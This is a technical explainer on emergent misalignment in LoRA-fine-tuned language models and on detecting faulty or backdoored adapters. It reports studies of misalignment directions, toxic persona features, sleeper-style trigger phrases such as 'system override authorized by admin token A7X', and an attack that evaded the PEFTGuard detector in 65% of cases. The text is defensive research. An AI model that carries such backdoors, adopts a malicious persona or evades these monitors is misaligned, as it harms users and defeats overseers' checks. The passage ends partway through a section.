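The models' misalignment extended beyond their training topic. In the model trained on extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. Both Qwen2.5-32B and the rank-1 adapters gave coherent answers over 99% of the time.

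The rank-1 adapter is small enough to analyse completely. The researchers attached it only to the MLP down-projection matrix in layer 24 of the model's 48 layers, and raised the learning rate and scaling factor. This matrix's output is added directly to the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. The adapter therefore adds its column b to the residual stream in proportion to a·x, the dot product of its row a with the input x. Training could have made a·x large for medical questions and close to zero for others, but the misaligned answers to other questions show that it did not do so reliably.

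### A direction for misalignment

The same researchers then trained nine rank-1 adapters in nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. They collected aligned and misaligned answers and averaged the model's activations, the numbers in the residual stream, over all the answer tokens of each kind. The difference gives a misalignment direction for each layer:

v = average activation in misaligned answers − average activation in aligned answers

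To ablate the direction, they removed the part of each activation h that lies along it. With v scaled to length one, this is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Ablating each layer's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to zero, and ablating a single direction reduced them to 1%. Ablating that same single direction in a very different model, which had 336 rank-32 adapters trained on extreme-sports advice, reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. Adding a direction from a medical fine-tune to the original chat model made it give misaligned answers up to half the time.

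The directions b and v both cause misalignment, but in the model with one adapter at layer 24 they were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only 0.04. They can still have the same effect partly because b contains a little of v. Removing v from b reduced misalignment by 30%, while removing v from the residual stream at the same layer reduced it by 76%. The two directions also have more similar effects in later layers, where the changes they caused had a similarity of 0.42. Comparing an adapter's columns with a known misalignment direction is therefore a poor test of whether the adapter is harmless, since a harmful adapter can have a similarity near zero.

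The researchers also examined how strongly each of the nine adapters was active in different answers. Two seemed to contribute specifically to medical misalignment and six to general misalignment. During fine-tuning, the model had apparently learned some of the narrow task as well as the broad disposition.

A direction from one fine-tune does not always work on another. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions in Olmo-3.1-32B. Those from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In the medical model, ablating its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. When using this method on a faulty adapter, it is therefore safer to extract the direction from that adapter than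 to reuse one from another fine-tune.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research post by the group that built the model organisms, studies the question by forcing a model to learn only the narrow task. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the bad behaviour to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. When the researchers added enough good advice to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

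What worked was a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other subjects

The KL divergence is zero when the fine-tuned model gives every token the same probability as the original chat model, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. With a large β, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So an adapter can store the narrow behaviour without the general one, but ordinary training does not produce this result.

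The researchers trained narrow and general versions of a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a steering vector, which is a fixed direction added to the activations. They compared the two versions in three ways.

- **Efficiency.** They multiplied each solution by a range of factors and measured its loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and usually needed a smaller change to the model to do so.
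- **Stability.** They mixed random noise y, at right angles to the trained values x, into each solution using x′ = √(1−ε²)x + εy. For the same amount of noise ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
- **Reversion.** They took the narrow solution, dropped the penalty and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions without using a penalty. They varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that preserved general alignment better at a similar or lower training loss.

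It is odd that a generally harmful model should be better at giving bad *medical* advice. One of the post's authors suggests that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and pays heavily when it fails. Suppose a generally misaligned model always gives the harmful token in the training data a probability of 0.5. Its loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A narrow model recognises the question as medical 90% of the time and then gives the token a probability of 0.7. In the other 10% of cases, it behaves like the original model and gives the token 0.001. Its average loss is

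0.9 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.001) ≈ 1.0

The narrow model gives the harmful token a higher probability on average, 0.63, but the rare failures cost it more than it gains.

A reader of the post objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming generally malicious. The author had not tested this, and the objection seems strong for a large adapter. It is weaker for a single rank-1 adapter, which can filter inputs using only one number, a·x. Another commenter proposed that changing a model's general manner is easier to learn than a rule linking particular inputs to particular outputs. That would explain why training reaches the general solution sooner, but not why the general solution has a lower loss.

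A model can have the general disposition too weakly for it to show in its answers. In the same experiment, some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers until the researchers multiplied the trained values by a larger factor.

### Persona features

The general solution would be easy to learn if pretraining had already produced most of it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for this solution in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

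Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and added each to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment. The ten with the strongest effect also reduced misalignment when subtracted from the fine-tuned models. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

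One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character would make the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, which lowers the loss, but it would also bring out the character's other behaviour. A reinforcement learning result provides some support for this. A model became broadly misaligned even though it received only a score for each answer it wrote and had no bad examples to copy. Because a single score carries so little information, the model probably already had the disposition.

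Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the behavioural tests did not yet detect misalignment. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so removing only the worst examples may not help much.

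Li and colleagues dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the centre of the training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relationship with distance. Form mattered as well as content, since rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

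This is good evidence against a uniform change of character. It does not rule out persona features, because fine-tuning could strengthen a feature most on prompts that resemble the training data. In the extreme case, called conditional misalignment, the harmful behaviour appears only on such prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews these explanations and others based on the intent the data implies or on the training process. It concludes that existing studies cannot test them against one another.

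### A causal test in Qwen2.5-32B

OpenAI does not release GPT-4o's weights, so other researchers cannot repeat the persona experiments on it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ran causal tests on Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights are public. They extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% with a random direction of the same size. The effect is small and is an average over three training runs. They left out a fourth run because it produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction.

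Ablation had a larger effect. In a model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction or the insecure-code model's direction made no difference.

Suppressing the misalignment direction during training had opposite effects on different data. When a LoRA adapter was trained on insecure code with the direction removed, 2.0% of its coherent prose answers were misaligned, against 5.1% with a random direction removed. But pushing the model away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice raised misaligned answers from 19% to 28%, and from 24% to 50% in the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Suppressing a misalignment direction while bad examples remain in the data can therefore make the final model more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated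 by moving further along the direction than it otherwise would have.

### Whether low rank causes the breadth

If the general solution is a shortcut, LoRA's low rank might force training to take it. Cundy (2025) argued this for the research organisation FAR.AI in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* On this view, a constrained adapter struggles to build new features for insecure code, so it strengthens an existing character that would write such code. Misalignment should then be highest at intermediate ranks, because a very small adapter learns too little and a very large one can learn to write insecure code directly.

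Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code three times at each of 18 ranks from 2 to 512, and found that misalignment peaked near rank 50. But the misalignment rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two of the test questions. Significant misalignment also remained at high ranks, where the theory predicts little. Cundy could not run the most direct test, full fine-tuning, because of memory limits.

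The model organisms researchers had run that test on other data. Full fine-tuning on harmful advice produced up to 36% misaligned answers in Qwen2.5-14B, so a low rank is not necessary. Drake and Eberstadt's results for the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B suggest that the answer depends on the data:

| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

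Among LoRA adapters, misalignment from training on insecure code fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. This fits the idea that more capacity reduces misalignment, but not Cundy's prediction of little misalignment at the lowest ranks. Higher-rank adapters also reached a lower training loss, so the comparison does not separate the effect of rank from the effect of how far training had gone. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed no such pattern.

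Drake and Eberstadt propose that insecure code is far from the model's existing notion of harmful behaviour, so a method with enough capacity can learn it separately, while bad medical advice is close to that notion, so learning it brings in other harmful behaviour under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Their direct measure of this distance only weakly separated the two datasets. Lack of storage can't be what stops LoRA from learning the code separately, since the estimates in the previous section suggest that even a rank-1 adapter on every matrix could hold 6,000 short code samples. Instead, that separate solution may be harder to reach when training a low-rank adapter. For someone training on advice, neither a higher rank nor full fine-tuning reliably prevents the harmful behaviour from spreading.

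### How common it is, and whether stopping early helps

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained rank-32 adapters on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both of two training runs. Three other models were in one run. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect.

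This low rate applies to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, which agrees with the strong effects of advice data in the model organisms. Their test prompts also concern harm and safety, so some of the misalignment they measured may be the trained behaviour itself rather than its spread to new subjects.

The researchers saved copies of the adapters during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping there preserved at least 90% of the task performance. In the medical-advice runs, misalignment appeared after the adapters had learned 39% of the task on average, and stopping early never preserved 90%. The researchers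 could not access intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

An earlier saved copy of a misaligned adapter is therefore worth testing before trying more difficult repairs. The test needs to be thorough, because a difference that is not significant in 720 answers may still exist, and the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under prompts designed to provoke misalignment.

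Details of a dataset can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with rank-1 and rank-32 adapters on Qwen2.5-14B, then realigned the model with good financial advice. The realigned model at first seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers had been much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. Earlier work had reported that a rank-1 adapter's direction turns sharply when misalignment appears. The researchers saw this turn in the first round of training but not in later ones, so it is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

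### Blocking the features during training

If a few features carry the general disposition, a training program could prevent them from growing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this with LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a method like that of Wang and colleagues to find 20 features in layer 20 that control misalignment, and added a penalty to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,original)²

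Here zₖ is the activity of feature k in the model during training, and zₖ,original is its activity in the original model on the same text. The penalty applies only when a feature becomes more active than it was in the original model. For features that become less active in misaligned models, the sign is reversed.

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice led to 40% misaligned answers. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. The features found with financial advice also worked on other subjects. Across six datasets, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while the models' success at giving the intended bad answers fell by only about 4%.

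These results came from a single pass over the data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. It also returned when they froze the later layers, which the penalty does not reach directly, so changes in those layers were not needed to restore it. The misalignment disappeared when they replaced the activations at layer 20 with the original model's as the model wrote each token. The signal was therefore already present at layer 20, the layer they were blocking, in a form that the 20 features did not capture.

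A new search of the same layer found other features that could control misalignment. Blocking these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower through further training. Because the bad examples remained in the data, the model could still lower its loss by becoming misaligned, and with enough training it did so through features that the penalty did not cover.

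## Checking an adapter for unwanted behaviour

The fastest checks use only the adapter file and take seconds. Checking outputs is slower because the model has to answer hundreds or thousands of prompts. The most demanding checks compare the model's activations with the adapter on and off, and someone must then interpret the differences. A fast check can pick out adapters that deserve a closer look, but no published fast check can show that an adapter is harmless.

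### Singular values from two small factorisations

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts each update to a standard form before comparing adapters, because many pairs of B and A give the same product. A neural network then takes this form as input and predicts what the adapter does and how well it performs. The conversion also gives the singular values with very little computation.

It starts with a QR factorisation, which writes a tall matrix as a product QR. The columns of Q have length one and lie at right angles to each other, and R is a small square matrix. Applying this to B and to the transpose of A gives

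B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

Q_B and Q_A preserve vector lengths, so the r by r matrix M = R_B R_Aᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as BA. If the singular value decomposition of M is UΣVᵀ, the update's output directions are the columns of Q_B U and its input directions are the columns of Q_A V. Multiplying the singular values by the scaling factor s gives the strengths used in the model.

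Suppose B has the columns (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and A has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Then R_B has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, R_A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and M has the rows (5, 0) and (1, 1). The singular values of M are 5.10 and 0.98. Their squares add up to 27, as do the squared entries of BA, and comparing these two sums is a quick way to catch a mistake in the code.

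Directly decomposing a 4096 by 4096 matrix takes more than a hundred billion arithmetic operations. At rank 16, the two QR factorisations and the 16 by 16 decomposition take a few million, so an ordinary computer can process every matrix in an adapter within seconds. Unlike a search for intruder dimensions, this computation doesn't require the base model.

### Detecting backdoors from the weights alone

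Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector that uses these singular values. They reasoned that a backdoor links a simple cue to a simple response, so it should concentrate the update in a few strong directions. They compute five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21. The last column of the table shows these statistics for the example matrix from the first section, which has rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2) and singular values 3 and 1.

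| Statistic | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 3 |
| Frobenius norm (overall size) | √(Σσⱼ²) | 3.16 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσⱼ | 0.75 |
| Entropy, with pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ | −Σpⱼ ln pⱼ | 0.56 |
| Kurtosis of the matrix entries | average of ((entry − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ | 1.36 |

The entropy is the logarithm of the effective rank defined earlier. Kurtosis is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. The four matrices give 20 numbers, which the detector standardises into a list z. Logistic regression then turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

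score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on adapters already known to be clean or poisoned. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. All three detectors correctly classified every adapter in a test on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model.

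Lelle also separated the two groups with a simpler statistic. Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of BA by √(d_in × d_out) for each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B, then took the standard deviation of the 196 values. All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones.

The two studies differ on what a backdoor looks like. Measures of concentration were among the more useful statistics in the first study but did little better than chance in Lelle's. This may be because the planted behaviours were different. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained adapters to produce the word HACKED, which their ordinary training data would hardly ever call for. Producing it could need a strong new output direction. Lelle's backdoor only made the classifier give one of its two usual labels.

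### How far to trust the weight detectors

Lelle's result was perfect, but the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean score, and all the adapters shared one task and one training recipe. A longer run or a higher learning rate could easily change the norms by more than 1%. When only the rank changed, a threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

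Lelle's statistic also failed on other base models. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 1 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.64 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on Llama-3.2-1B. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the 7B model, the random seed used for training affected the statistic more than the poison did. On Llama, a different statistic, the average norm, separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because a meaningless statistic would separate them by chance one time in ten, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

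The first study used far more adapters, but all the poisoned ones were made for the study with two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The test adapters were made the same way as the training adapters, so the perfect score shows that the detector recognises new examples of an attack it was trained on.

An older detector gives a better idea of what happens with an unfamiliar attack. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters and trained a neural network on the full update matrices instead of a few statistics. It was 98% to 100% accurate on the kinds of attack it had trained on. When they trained it on one of four attack types and tested it on another, its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations, where guessing would give 50%. The AUC stayed between 0.66 and 0.97, so the scores still partly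 separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Training on three types and averaging several detectors raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%, which suggests that variety in the training attacks matters more than a perfect score on one type.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to evade it. Sun and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained a copy of PEFTGuard and then made small, calculated changes to the poisoned adapters. At one setting, 65% of the poisoned adapters escaped detection, the backdoors still worked 79% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%. The researchers consider their detector robust because evading it tends to damage the backdoor, but many attackers would accept the damage at this setting. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade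 detection.

Checking only the attention matrices can miss what the MLP matrices hold. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered inputs while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the MLP down-projection in layers 18 to 21 cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapter that wasn't poisoned. The adapter, trained on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, followed a learned rule in 92% of games when the researchers kept only its MLP part, and in 7% when they kept only its attention part.

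None of these studies tested adapters trained on honest mistakes, and there is little reason to expect the detectors to work on them. Wrong answers scattered through a dataset do not form a single link between a cue and a response. If most of the answers are wrong, the adapter learns a different task, and its singular values may look ordinary. The rank-1 adapters that produced broad misalignment in the previous section have a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0 regardless of what they learned.

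A planted word can sometimes be read directly from an adapter's weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues converted the strongest output direction of one attention matrix into a ranked list of tokens. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the first token of the planted word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the top 20. But *From LoRA to Language* tried a similar reading on three ALFWorld adapters and found that, in each, most of the game's command words ranked first in some layer and direction. Someone who looks through enough directions for a suspicious word is likely to find it, so the same search needs to be run on a clean adapter for comparison.

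### Screening 10,000 adapters

A weight check is cheap enough to run on a whole public hub, where bad adapters are probably rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 adapters are bad, and that a detector catches 99% of bad adapters and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The expected numbers are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Good | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

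Only 9.9 of the 109.8 flagged adapters, or 9%, are bad. The screening is still useful because it leaves about 110 adapters to examine instead of 10,000, but it would be a poor basis for deleting them or accusing their authors. For half of the flagged adapters to be bad, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. No published test comes close to establishing a rate that low. Even finding no false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, which would mean about 600 false alarms here.

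A second check with the same error rates would leave about 9.8 bad adapters and one good one still flagged, so 91% of the adapters that failed both checks would be bad. This assumes the two checks make their mistakes independently. Two detectors that both react to an unusual learning rate would wrongly flag many of the same adapters. A check on outputs is a better second step than another weight statistic because it measures something different.

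The calculation changes if an adapter has already misbehaved. If it had a 50% chance of being bad before the check, a positive result from this detector raises that chance to 99%.

### Probing the outputs

An output check runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, called a probe set, and compares its answers with those of the base model or of a clean adapter for the same task. This is the most direct check for an adapter trained on a dataset with mistakes, since the errors should appear on ordinary inputs. The correct answers need to come from outside that dataset, because a test set split off from it contains the same kinds of mistakes, and the adapter will score well by repeating them. To detect a broad disposition, the probe set needs both questions that resemble the training data and questions far from its subject, because the misalignment may appear only under certain conditions.

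Backdoors are harder because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Lelle's detector tries a list of 21 phrases, placing each one in front of the 60 test prompts that the classifier should label as injections. For each phrase p, it records the share rₚ of prompts that the adapter wrongly labels as benign. It then computes two statistics:

mean attack rate = average of rₚ over all phrases

outlier gap = largest rₚ − mean attack rate

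A large outlier gap means one phrase works much better than the others, as happens with a narrow backdoor. A high mean attack rate means many phrases work. The adapter trained on no poisoned examples had an outlier gap of about 0.02, while the one trained on 25 had a gap of 0.70. The whole test takes 1,260 one-word answers.

The list does not have to contain the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to similar phrases. Lelle tested other openings on adapters trained on 25 examples with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The table gives the share of injections that got past the classifier. The Llama column covers only the two of three adapters in which the backdoor worked reliably.

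| Opening phrase | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
| Other RFC numbers, with a section | 92% | 21–26% |
| Other standards, with a section | 20% | 43–48% |
| Other standards, without a section | 16% | 54–59% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |

The Qwen adapter had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number. Changing the number, the section or the capital letters made little difference, but a reference to an ISO standard in the same form seldom worked. The Llama adapters, trained on the same data, had instead learned to respond to the opening word "per", and even a phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked at least 85% of the time. A tester therefore can't predict from the trigger's form which part of it the model will learn to respond to.

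On the 34 Qwen adapters, both statistics perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, even when Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list. When Lelle removed every phrase containing "RFC", the outlier gap detected 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters and the mean attack rate detected 26. The missed adapters had been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor. The thresholds also worked without adjustment on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, which makes this method more portable than the norm statistic. But those two tests included only one clean adapter each, so they give little evidence about false alarms.

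A more serious problem is that the outlier gap failed completely when the list of phrases lacked the trigger. Lelle trained further adapters with a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". The backdoor worked 79% of the time on average but didn't respond to any other category of phrase on the list. This matters because a tester can't try every phrase an attacker might choose.

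To use the detector, the tester also has to know what a bad answer looks like. For a classifier, it is the wrong label. A chat model might respond to its trigger by recommending a product, leaking data or writing insecure code, and each needs its own scoring. A clean result means only that the listed phrases did not produce the faults the tester measured.

### Comparing activations with the adapter on and off

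Activations can reveal what an adapter learned on text that has nothing to do with its training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they took the activation h in the middle layer and averaged the difference:

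δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

Switching off a detachable adapter gives the model as it was before fine-tuning, which can then be compared with the model with the adapter on. Averaging the differences across texts removes most of what is particular to each text and leaves what the fine-tuning adds to all of them.

To turn δ into words, they inserted it into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat its last item, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks", "options", "investments" and "high". They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model wrote about tripling risk to increase returns.

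To test whether such clues are enough, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to identify what each of 33 models had been trained on. These included models with planted false facts, models trained on bad advice and one that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| What GPT-5 had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
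|---|---|---|
| Activation clues, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation clues, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No clues, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a model trained on bad medical advice, naming either the medical topic or the bad advice was enough. The method is therefore good at showing where to look but less good at identifying details. From the clues alone, GPT-5 reliably recognised harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six models trained on bad advice.

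The clues are strong because each model's training examples all have something in common. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along δ with the original model's. This made the models worse at predicting their training data, so the constant shift had been helping them fit it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the clues. When there was as much unrelated text as original training data, GPT-5's average grade never rose above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. A few hundred bad examples in a large, varied dataset would probably also leave few readable traces, so this method suits adapters trained on one narrow subject.

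*From LoRA to Language* computes a similar difference for each of several adapters trained on related tasks, then subtracts the average to leave what is specific to each adapter. Someone with a suspect adapter could instead subtract the difference for a clean adapter trained on the same task, which would remove the clues that only reveal the subject.

### Monitoring inputs for a hidden trigger

An average over ordinary text can't show a backdoor that ordinary text never activates. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a monitor that runs while people use the model. It uses the 20 strongest output directions of the weight change in each layer's attention output matrix and another 20 from the layer's MLP down-projection. For a LoRA adapter, the QR method above gives these directions, but no more per matrix than the adapter's rank. For each input, the monitor measures the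 cosine similarity between the model's activations and every direction. It records the lowest and highest values so far and flags any input that produces a value outside that range.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor checks more inputs. If n harmless inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs this chance is at most 0.26%.

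Zhong and Raghunathan tested five LoRA models that other researchers had given backdoors. In four of them, the monitor flagged every triggered input by the time the model had finished its answer. In the fifth, it had flagged 67% by then, and only 27% before the model began to answer. False alarms stayed below 0.5% in all five. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the fifth result was weak because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary inputs used to set the normal range. The monitor did much better in a second run with different words.

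More generally, the monitor can detect a trigger only when it appears in an input, so it can't show that an adapter is safe before use. It also widens the range it counts as normal after each flagged input, so a second use of the same trigger may go unflagged unless the operator acts on the first. Its advantage over Lelle's phrase list is that nobody has to guess the trigger or define a bad answer.

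### Training a model to describe its own adapter

The newest methods prompt a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. Models usually can't do this unaided, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a second adapter to help. They first made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which caused the model to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, when the prompt began with a secret code. They then used 4,660 of these to train a single rank-16 adapter that, when applied on top of any of them, would make the model name the hidden topic. They kept the other 100 for testing.

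On the test adapters for Qwen3-4B, the method's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 on average for similarity to the true topic. Asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The question put to the model did not contain the secret code, so the method found behaviour that ordinary probing would miss. The method still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character of a kind absent from its training.

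The method could not find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 test cases right on any of the five base models. They suggest that a model can produce a hidden behaviour more easily than it can work backwards to the input that triggers it. The method also failed to carry over to other kinds of training. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 when asked to summarise the news stories a model had learned, against 4.22 for one trained on that task.

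*Introspection Adapters* (2026) addresses this narrowness by training one adapter on models with many kinds of planted behaviour, including some that answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. A further training stage uses pairs of descriptions, one true and one of an unrelated behaviour. This training requires fine-tuned models whose behaviour is already known. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines alignment changes beyond such planted behaviours, which is closer to the case of a dataset that went wrong by accident. For now, a description from an introspection adapter is best treated as a hypothesis. If it includes a topic or a fault, the tester can write prompts about it and see whether the suspect adapter behaves that way.

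## Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Someone who has a faulty adapter and its training data can try to find the examples responsible for the fault. Researchers define an example's effect on an output as how the output would change if the training run had left that example out. Retraining without the example would show this directly, but two runs on the same data differ slightly because of random choices, such as the order of the examples, which can hide a single example's effect. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model to measure the effects of just 50 examples. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from gradients, without retraining.

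### The influence estimate

The estimate needs a number φ that measures the behaviour and changes smoothly with the weights. For a memorised string, the string's log-probability works. A broad disposition is harder to measure. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses a misaligned model's answers to 44 questions, ten per question, with each answer scored for alignment by another model. It weights each answer's log-probability by the answer's score minus the average score for that question, so features that all the answers share, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

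Let θ be the adapter's trained values, n the number of examples and ℓₖ the loss on example k. If training has reached a minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero there. Giving example k a small extra weight ε moves the minimum by some amount Δθ. The gradient of the average loss then changes by about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the new minimum the total gradient is again zero:

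HΔθ + ε∇ℓₖ ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓₖ

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so leaving one out means setting ε to −1/n. Multiplying the movement by the gradient of the behaviour gives

change in φ ≈ (1/n) ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ

The gradient ∇ℓₖ describes how the example's loss changes with the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where changing the weights would sharply increase the loss on the other examples. The gradient ∇φ gives the effect of that change on the behaviour.

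### Three examples and one weight

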